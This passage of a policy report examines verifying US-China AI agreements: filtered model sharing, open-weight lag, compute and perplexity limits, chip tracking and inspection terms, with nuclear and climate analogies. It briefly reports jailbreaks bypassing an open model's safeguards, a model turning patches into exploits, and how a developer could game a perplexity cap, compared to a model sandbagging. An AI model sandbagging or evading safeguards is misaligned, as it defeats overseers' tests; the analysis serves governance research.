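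Downloading a model costs even less. In August 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against protected versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison. But outside tests also found the model dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that a browser maker had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

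Licence terms do little to stop misuse of a downloaded model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although their licence prohibited this. It also notes that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

Theft becomes more attractive when the supplier shares a filtered model and keeps a complete one on its own servers. A thief who copies the complete model doesn't have to train one, so inspectors counting chips in the thief's country would see nothing unusual. Suspicion is already high between the main rivals. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported accusations of AI theft in the same week the two governments were discussing incident alerts.

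A developer can also copy a stronger model's behaviour without getting its weights, by sending it a great many questions and training a weaker model on the answers. This method is called distillation. A company that hosts its model can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, but a recipient that has the weights can generate as many answers as its chips allow without the supplier ever knowing. A model trained on data filtered to remove virology can't pass on that knowledge, but it can still pass on general skill at reasoning and programming, so the recipient has less training left to do.

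### How long an agreed line lasts

Any agreement to share safe models has to specify which capabilities are safe to share. Excluding the others loses its value once a model with the excluded capabilities and without safeguards is available to everyone, which tends to happen within months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities (attacking and defending computer systems). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months.

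Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single figure hides which capabilities open models have matched. This is a fair warning, especially since none of these figures measures help with biological weapons. But even the longest estimated lag is short for an international agreement. Suppose a supplier blocks a cyber capability that closed models have just acquired, and spends three months testing the safeguard before delivery. If an open model offers the same capability six months after closed models acquired it, the safeguard gives only three months of protection, even if nobody removes it. A release rule could lengthen the lag, but only if companies like Z.ai had to follow it.

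Falling costs also make the line less effective. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

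Those are prices for running a model. The parties to an agreement that limits training need to know how quickly the computing required to train a model of a given capability falls, which is less certain. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 took little more than a quarter of the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, yet it scores 148 on Epoch's general capability index against GPT-4's 126. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computing needed to match an existing model falls about 60-fold a year. Commenters disputed this, and parts of the same data suggest a fall of 16- to 26-fold.

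The effect on a training limit is easy to calculate. If a dangerous capability currently takes k times as much computing as the agreement allows, and that requirement falls g-fold a year, the limit keeps the capability out of reach for

T = ln k / ln g years

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Limit set 10 times below the danger | Limit set 100 times below |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17 months | 34 months |
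| 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The rates are only illustrative, since the lower two come from the price of running models and nobody has measured any of them for dangerous capabilities. But a limit ten times stricter lasts only twice as long. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring smaller computing sites under inspection.

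*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) draws a more comforting conclusion from the same trend. It argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because leading models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good argument about commercial competition, but an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack, even if it isn't the best value on the market.

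The lag can still help defenders. Before models like GLM-5.3 arrived, Anthropic had given selected defenders early access to a restricted model, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Six months is a useful head start against flaws that somebody can repair, but no software update will protect people against a new pathogen. Even with software flaws, the experiment by Ament and colleagues showed that publishing a repair can help an attacker who acts before users install the update.

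### Looking for chips, runs and people

Because training needs many chips, inspectors would start by looking for them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a single analysis showing that outsiders can detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. Nobody knows the smallest site that outsiders could detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment has been studied too little. A site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size in that analysis, could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in under six months.

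Enough chips are missing to fill such sites. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At about $31,000 each, $3 billion would buy some 96,000 H100s.

A government could also avoid owning chips by renting them abroad through a front company. IAPS therefore wants checks on who is using the chips, as well as on where they are and what they are being used for. It expects that exporters, accredited auditors or the US Commerce Department could start checking users within about a year. These checks would mostly involve company ownership and business records, so a safeguard inside a shared model would not reduce the work.

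At declared sites, inspectors would have to check operators' claims about what they are training. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Scher and Thiergart would exclude sites that are too small to matter, though joint training runs mean that even a site with 5,000 chips may need monitoring. If a government were trying to disguise training, they doubt that a verifier could distinguish it from other work by electricity use alone. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn each kind of work's pattern of electricity use before they leave.

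Other researchers are trying to reduce how much trust the instruments require. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a group of chips, without a processor that both sides have to trust. A verifier could then compare the record with the operator's declaration. The instruments would still have to be attached to the right chips, so they cannot help with a site that inspectors have not found.

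People can tell inspectors about things that instruments miss. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, partly because they can test almost any kind of claim, including claims about chip production and research practices. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of telling an inspector about it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 18 per cent. Real employees don't decide independently, and a government would pick loyal staff and might threaten their families, so interviews need some protection for those who talk, perhaps including a way out of the country.

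Interviews are also intrusive in a way that counting chips is not, because engineers at a leading laboratory know its commercial secrets and sometimes its military ones. Their employer would want to control what they say. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before the technology does.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues from nuclear experience that good verification means avoiding worst-case planning. A party that insisted on finding every hidden server would never sign an agreement. Inspectors could reasonably concentrate on projects big enough to change the balance between states, but the smallest such project needs fewer chips each year.

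### Two proposals for dividing the work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains their draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the computing the ban would allow.

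Nobody could keep more than the computing power of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the level that requires approval and about five years to reach the banned level. The rule would therefore allow small-scale work but make it slow to break the ban with one unmonitored group of chips. Someone could still break it faster with many such groups, so the coalition would have to look for them.

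Verification would depend mostly on people at first. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips they found, and would start by checking whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant controls for the chips, which would later allow more uses with fewer inspections.

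The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better methods would gradually make the limit less effective. If the computing needed to train a given model fell fivefold a year, somebody could train one as good as Kimi K2.5 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 13 months. Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre does, so enforcing this restriction would probably depend more on interviews than on instruments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studying how to verify such restrictions could also help people evade them.

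If each country relies on its own police to find its hidden chips, its rivals have little reason to believe what the police report. Scher and colleagues therefore support separate verification efforts by the United States and China, which in effect means accepting some spying.

The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on November 24, 2026. In it, Chinese and Western researchers ask how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that each could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Broadly, oversight is done by people such as auditors, and infrastructure means the chips and data centres. Proof would include cryptographic methods like FlashProve. Lawfare suggests that such methods could let the two countries verify an AI treaty without revealing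 their secrets.

The MIRI draft uses inspectors first and instruments later. Shih and colleagues leave more room for the choice to depend on the claim being checked. For example, a proof might suit a claim about which model produced an answer, and would spare the developer a visit. But a proof covers only computing that a party has declared, so it can't show that there is no hidden data centre. To check for capabilities that a country might get elsewhere, both approaches still depend on finding chips and talking to people.

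They also differ about whether the mechanisms are ready. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, and say that political will is what's missing. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. Both can be right, because inspectors with continuous access can make up for immature devices. But the United States and China have not yet agreed to verify even a promise about military decisions. A small agreement to check claims about declared models seems a more likely start than the MIRI draft, though it would not address undeclared models.

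### Whether access buys restraint

Supporters of sharing can reply that a government with a good model has less reason to build its own. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues similarly that states will have far less reason to stockpile restricted chips if open models close behind the leaders are good enough for most business and core military uses. But it presents this as a further obstacle to nuclear-style control, because there would no longer be a small set of companies or hardware to control. The MIRI draft also uses access as an incentive, offering infrastructure for permitted uses to countries that join.

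Sharing could also make violations easier to recognise. If every member can have a good model for medicine or programming, a government caught building a secret training centre can't easily claim that it built the centre only to help its hospitals. The 1946 consultants hoped for the same clarity when they proposed counting any national uranium mine as a violation.

A safe shared model lacks the capabilities that a military might want, so it could satisfy the health ministry while leaving the defence ministry as interested as before in having its own. A recipient may also want its own model because it fears a hidden flaw in the supplier's, or expects the supplier to withhold new versions after a quarrel.

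The nuclear record is mixed, and political scientists still disagree about whether civilian nuclear help made weapons programmes more or less likely. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and under this policy, known as Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries. India accepted a Canadian reactor and American heavy water on a promise of peaceful use, then used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plutonium-extraction plant in the mid-1970s, under American pressure that included threats to its civilian nuclear programme. Most countries that received help never built a bomb, but many of them would probably not have built one anyway.

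The South Korean case suggests that access encourages restraint mainly when the supplier can still withhold something. An AI supplier can't withhold weights it has already delivered, so its leverage would have to come from chips, repairs and the next model. The next model would be worth having, since rapid progress will probably make it more capable and cheaper to run. But a recipient that lost access could switch to open-weight models about four months behind the leading models. Unless the supplier also controlled the recipient's chips, the penalty for cheating would be fairly small.

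There is little direct evidence from AI itself, because no country appears to have given up training its own models in exchange for someone else's. The countries most likely to accept such a bargain may be the ones that matter least. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Everyone else has shared less than a fifth, so many of the governments promising not to train a leading model would have struggled to train one anyway. Their promises could still save inspectors some visits, but most of the chips would be in the United States and China, which have the strongest reasons to keep building.

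## Whether unproven fixes become excuses for weak institutions

Even a built-in safeguard that works could weaken an agreement if governments trust it so much that they neglect the inspectors who would discover its failure. The worry is that a promised technical fix makes control seem less urgent, so governments put it off, and when the fix fails or never arrives, they have no inspectors, laws or budgets to fall back on.

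The timing condition for inspections gives an idea of the cost. The longest safe interval between inspections is just under U + B − R, that is, the undoing time plus the building time, minus the time for detection and response. Neglect makes R longer, because an agency that has lost its staff must recruit and train new people before it can investigate anything. With invented numbers, and B at four months:

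| Situation | U | R | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, working agency | 0 | 2 months | 2 months |
| One-year safeguard, working agency | 12 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| One-year safeguard, neglected agency | 12 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| Safeguard fails at once, neglected agency | 0 | 14 months | No interval is short enough |

A safeguard does net harm if the neglect it causes adds more to R than the safeguard adds to U. Here, each year of neglect cancels a year of protection. If the safeguard then fails, the parties are much worse off than if they had never had it.

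### What would count as evidence

Opinion polls or officials' private papers could show that a promised fix made control seem less necessary. To show that a government delayed control because of the fix, a historian would look for a specific measure under discussion and an official who cited the fix as a reason to drop it. Tests would show whether the fix failed. Whether any institution could back it up would be clear from staff numbers, budgets and legal powers.

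It is much harder to know what the government would have done without the fix. Governments put off controls because they are expensive, because industries lobby against them, or because a rival refuses to cooperate. If a minister had already decided against inspection and mentioned a technical fix only in the press release, the fix did not displace inspection.

The worry has some theoretical support. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which investment in safety can increase risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that governments seriously considered radical plans for atomic control only between about 1944 and 1951. If such opportunities are brief, delaying control for a few years may mean losing the chance altogether.

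### From denaturing to reprocessing

Denaturing provides evidence only for the first step. The public overrated it in 1946, but Manhattan Project scientists corrected the error within two weeks, in a statement reproduced by Atomic Archive. The talks failed for other reasons, and no government appears to have given up inspection because of denaturing. The quick correction depended on scientists who knew the secret facts and on a government willing to let them publish a warning about its own plan.

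American claims about reprocessing, which means dissolving spent reactor fuel to recover the plutonium, lasted longer. The usual method, PUREX, produces pure plutonium. The United States had done no commercial reprocessing since the 1970s, partly to discourage other countries from starting. In February 2006 the Energy Department announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which would bring reprocessing back. Countries that refrained from enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel would get a reliable supply of reactor fuel, a supply bargain of the kind people now propose for AI.

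The department said its new methods would be proliferation-resistant because they would leave the plutonium mixed with other elements from the spent fuel. This is similar to denaturing but weaker, because these elements are chemically different from plutonium. A government with a reprocessing plant already has most of what it needs to separate them. Jungmin Kang and Frank von Hippel had calculated in 2005 that the mixture would give off far too little radiation to protect it from thieves the way spent fuel's radiation does.

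The official assessments came later. In December 2008 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that works on nonproliferation, concluded in a published draft that the new methods offered little advantage against a government running its own plant. In July 2009 Robert Bari of Brookhaven National Laboratory and colleagues from other national laboratories published *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing*, which compared three alternatives with PUREX. They found only a modest reduction in risk, mainly the risk from terrorists and other non-state groups.

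The claim helped weaken a control, since the US government used it to justify abandoning a restraint it had kept for about thirty years. But the programme never built a plant. A National Academies committee advised against it in 2007, Congress cut its funding, and the Obama administration cancelled the American reprocessing plans in 2009. The partnership had also included work on better IAEA safeguards, so its designers did not intend the new chemistry to replace inspectors. Displacement began here but was never completed, because independent experts and a sceptical legislature had time to intervene before anybody had spent billions on a plant.

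American officials found the claim harder to take back abroad. South Korea needed American consent to treat its spent fuel by pyroprocessing, a method that officials in Washington had earlier promoted as proliferation-resistant. In 2011 a State Department official said publicly that the United States now considered pyroprocessing a form of reprocessing. The two governments began a ten-year joint study, and their 2015 nuclear agreement still left the matter open. A supplier of AI models that had advertised a safeguard and then lost confidence in it could face a similar dispute with every recipient.

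### Promised technologies and climate policy

Climate researchers have studied this worry more than anyone else. They use the term "mitigation deterrence" for cases where the prospect of removing carbon from the air, or of cooling the planet artificially, leads people to cut emissions less.

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced three decades of climate policy. As governments restated their goals, from stabilising emissions to limiting temperature, modellers added new technologies, including carbon capture and later carbon removal, that made the goals look achievable. McLaren and Markusson argue that these promises repeatedly let governments defer action. Many of the technologies arrived late. In 2009, the International Energy Agency called for 100 large carbon-capture projects by 2020,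 but only about a quarter of that number were operating by then. This history shows that promises and delay occurred together, but the same would have happened if governments had been reluctant to act for other reasons and had welcomed any promise available.

Experiments can isolate the effect of promising a fix, and several have found little or no effect. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and colleagues told some of their more than 650 German participants that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could partly offset warming. Those participants then did more to reduce emissions than the others, apparently because the spraying frightened them.

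That result may not carry over to AI safeguards, which are meant to be reassuring. Carbon removal is probably a closer comparison because few people find it alarming. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found that learning about carbon removal indirectly reduced American participants' support for policies to cut emissions, by making climate change seem less threatening. The effect was small, but it supports the first step of the displacement claim.

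All these experiments tested members of the public, but an AI agreement would depend on officials, legislators and companies. Some of them would gain from weaker controls, and they could use the fix to argue for weaker controls even if they were not persuaded that it works and nobody's sense of danger had changed.

British energy policy provides some evidence about government decisions. In 2009 the government said that a new coal power station would have to capture the carbon from at least 300 megawatts of its output from the day it opened. A large new gas station only had to be "capture ready", which meant leaving space for the equipment and showing that the owner could probably add it later. Nobody built a new coal station, but companies opened large gas stations, and fifteen years later none of these was capturing its carbon. The government cancelled two funding competitions for carbon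 capture, in 2011 and 2015.

The comparison is imperfect because gas was also cheaper and less polluting than coal, and Britain had old power stations to replace, so it would probably have approved some gas stations anyway. Still, the government gave coal developers permission only for a fix that worked, but accepted a plausible promise of the same technology from gas developers. Once the gas stations were running, it had little power to make the developers keep that promise. Permission to share a model's weights would be even harder to reverse.

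### Chip tracking and looser export controls

The original version of the US Chip Security Act suggested that tracking exported AI chips might allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more partner countries. If Congress loosened the controls and the tracking then failed, more chips would already be abroad.

Events have not followed that course so far. Nvidia announced its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). That month, President Trump agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to China. The condition he announced was a 25 per cent share of the revenue for the US government. No public evidence suggests that the tracking tool influenced the decision, although the timing would fit a trade of tracking for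 access.

In late 2026, tracking came with stricter controls. When Nvidia made the tracking tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, it said the data would support audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It also began looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer, and left it to Congress and the administration to decide which chips countries of concern may buy and how many. If Nvidia hoped these steps would head off legislation, they failed. Within days, the Chip Security Act was on its way into the annual defence bill, alongside a measure against selling advanced chips to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* also assesses location checks as a tool for enforcing export controls, not as a reason to relax them.

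There was also little inspection for the technology to displace. In 2023 one American export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. A tool that identifies which warehouse this officer should visit makes inspection more useful. Displacement would be visible later if officials began citing tracking in the department's budget requests as a reason not to hire more people.

### OpenAI's proposal to cap capability

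In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a technical measure for a different purpose, deciding when companies should stop making their models more capable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits using perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

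Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed it on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that putting people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

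*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought the perplexity measure was much better than a limit on computing alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently. A limit on training operations doesn't account for those gains, but perplexity falls when a developer finds a better way to pretrain a model on the same chips. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures, which gave competitors useful information.

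Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures too, but thought perplexity had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes them.

Perplexity does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Lorica (2026) cites a similar pair, GPT-4o and o3, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

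Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that rate held under a limit, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to leading closed models. Progress could easily slow less than this, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the kinds of training it doesn't cover.

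Kaplan's third point is that this shift in effort could make models riskier, because reinforcement learning may be more likely than pretraining to produce behaviour developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

A developer could still cheat easily by changing its training to raise the loss without making the model less capable. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.6 and the next most likely word 0.2. If the developer changes these to 0.4 and 0.3, the loss on that word rises from 0.51 to 0.92, but the model's first choice stays the same. A verifier might well notice this trick, but subtler ones probably exist. A company that wants to stay under a capability limit needs its model to look weak, so the verifier has the same problem as a tester who suspects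 that a model is underperforming on purpose.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interests, but these arguments don't depend on trusting Anthropic. Kaplan recommends also tracking how capable models are once their training is complete, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would be better measures of danger, but outsiders would need far more access to check them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI is speeding up AI research.

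No government has dropped a rule because of the proposed cap, so it is too early to say that the cap has displaced anything. The proposal ties the first limit to people's ability to monitor models, which could give inspectors more to do. It names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty, which is a warning sign, but a company's opening proposal can reasonably leave those for governments to settle.

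A broader framework that a leading AI developer proposed to American policymakers offers stronger evidence of the pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that the framework gave far more detail on preemption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, than on how to measure models, where to set the thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress enacted preemption first, existing state controls would disappear before their replacement was ready. The framework is only a proposal, and Congress could easily change the order.

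Critics have accused OpenAI of using policy ideas as cover for avoiding regulation. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose view of the company's April proposals was more mixed. He thought the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good, but pointed to lobbying by OpenAI executives through a political committee that favours industry-friendly policies. Such motives would make displacement more likely, but they don't show that it has happened.

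### Inspection demands that no rival will accept

A government that wants no agreement can also ask for more inspection than its rival will allow. It then looks tougher on cheating than the people who want a deal, and the rival gets the blame when talks fail.

Chemical weapons are a good example. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of a worldwide ban at a conference in Geneva. It would have let inspectors into a very wide range of government sites at any time and at short notice. Many observers suspected that some American officials liked the demand because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted such mandatory inspections. American officials then had to think harder about letting foreigners into their own secret facilities, and by 1991 the United States was proposing weaker terms. The convention that countries signed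 in 1993 lets a government limit what inspectors see on these visits, and three decades later no party had requested one.

Waiting for a perfect inspection system can also do harm by delaying a useful first step. The first US-Soviet agreements to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other equipment outside the other country's territory to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide missiles from it, and they set up a joint commission to discuss doubts. Fifteen years later, they agreed to send inspectors to each other's missile bases. If the United States had insisted on those inspectors in 1972, the two countries would probably have had no agreement to build on.

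Fear that a safeguard will displace stronger measures can block useful safeguards. Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) tested this kind of fear in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*. Groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, while the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary prevention. The other players kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided geoengineering and their groups did worse. Diplomats who reject a modest safeguard because it might make other governments complacent could be making the same mistake.

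This is a serious argument for AI because the United States and China currently have no inspection agreement that a built-in safeguard could weaken. Hatz cites Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing safety information about complex technologies required a high degree of trust and close technical cooperation, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A joint project on a simple technology might therefore be a better start than a demand to see a rival's most valuable models.

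First steps do not always lead further. The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and a treaty banning underground tests did not open for signature for another 33 years. Unlike the test ban, the missile agreements gave the two sides a commission and regular work to do together.

By that standard, location checks are a better first measure than a filtered model. Somebody has to run the landmark servers and visit chips that stop responding, so the parties would gain trained staff and experience in resolving false alarms. A supplier that hands over a filtered model and leaves may build no institution. A supplier that wants the safeguard to lead to something stronger has to write the continuing work into the agreement.

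### Terms that could prevent displacement

The parties could allow fewer inspections only on the basis of how long it took to undo a safeguard in tests. The governments that an overestimate of this time would harm would choose a team to attack the safeguard, with an agreed budget and a bonus for breaking it. If the team had not broken it after six months, the parties would credit no more than six months, because that is all the test has shown. They should also divide the result by a safety factor. A factor of ten is not excessive, because independent teams have broken published defences at least ten times faster than the original papers suggested. A safeguard that lasted 60 days would then count for six days, extending a two-month inspection interval to two months and six days.

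Suppliers would complain that such a rule gives them little reason to improve their safeguards. They would still get the full benefit of any real improvement against theft and casual misuse, but would have to wait for evidence before their inspections were reduced. The parties would also need to keep changing the tests, because suppliers will learn to pass any fixed test that reduces their inspections.

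The credit a safeguard earns toward fewer inspections should expire. Suppose a safeguard is credited with taking 12 months to undo, and a year later attackers can buy five times as much computing for the same money. If they can spread the work across more chips, the undoing time falls to 2.4 months. With four months to build and two months to respond, the longest safe interval between inspections drops from 14 months to 4.4. An annual review would therefore have to base the schedule on the undoing time expected at the end of the year, not the one measured at the start. Inspections should return to their full frequency if the parties fail to agree on a renewal, since a party that benefits from fewer inspections could otherwise delay the review. The IAEA similarly reconsiders each year whether a country still qualifies for its broader conclusion.

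A treaty could also revive full inspection rights when a safeguard fails. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how to stop a violator's allies from blocking such a clause. If a participant formally complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, even if every other member objected. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

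Restoring the penalties on Iran did not restore the inspectors' access. Iran had stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021 and had suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes. A clause can restore penalties automatically because other countries impose them, but the inspected government has to let inspectors in. An AI agreement should therefore keep some inspections going even when the safeguard looks excellent, so that inspectors know the sites and a refusal to admit them is immediately obvious.

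The agency would also need spare staff. Every copy of a shared model has the same safeguard, so one published attack could defeat it in all of them on the same day. If the safeguard fails and the safe interval between visits drops from a year to two months, an agency covering 20 countries has to make 120 visits a year instead of 20. Whoever finds the attack may keep it secret, so the clause should apply as soon as a test team defeats the safeguard, without waiting for evidence that anyone has misused the model.

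Even with all these terms, nobody can withdraw the weights. Özcan and colleagues recommend releasing models in tiers, with more openness only as developers demonstrate more safety. To show how little a voluntary promise can guarantee, they point out that Meta had its own safety framework when it released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, but published no assessment of the models against it.

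A supplier could use the same tiered approach with states, sharing a less capable model first and a better one after several years of successful tests and inspections. The supplier should get the recipient to accept the inspection terms before delivery, when the supplier has the most leverage. The parties should also work out what would happen if the undoing time fell to zero the day after delivery. If the recipient would still need four months to build something dangerous, more frequent inspections could contain the failure. If it would need only a week, reviving inspection rights would be too late, and the supplier should not hand over the weights relying on a safeguard that might fail.
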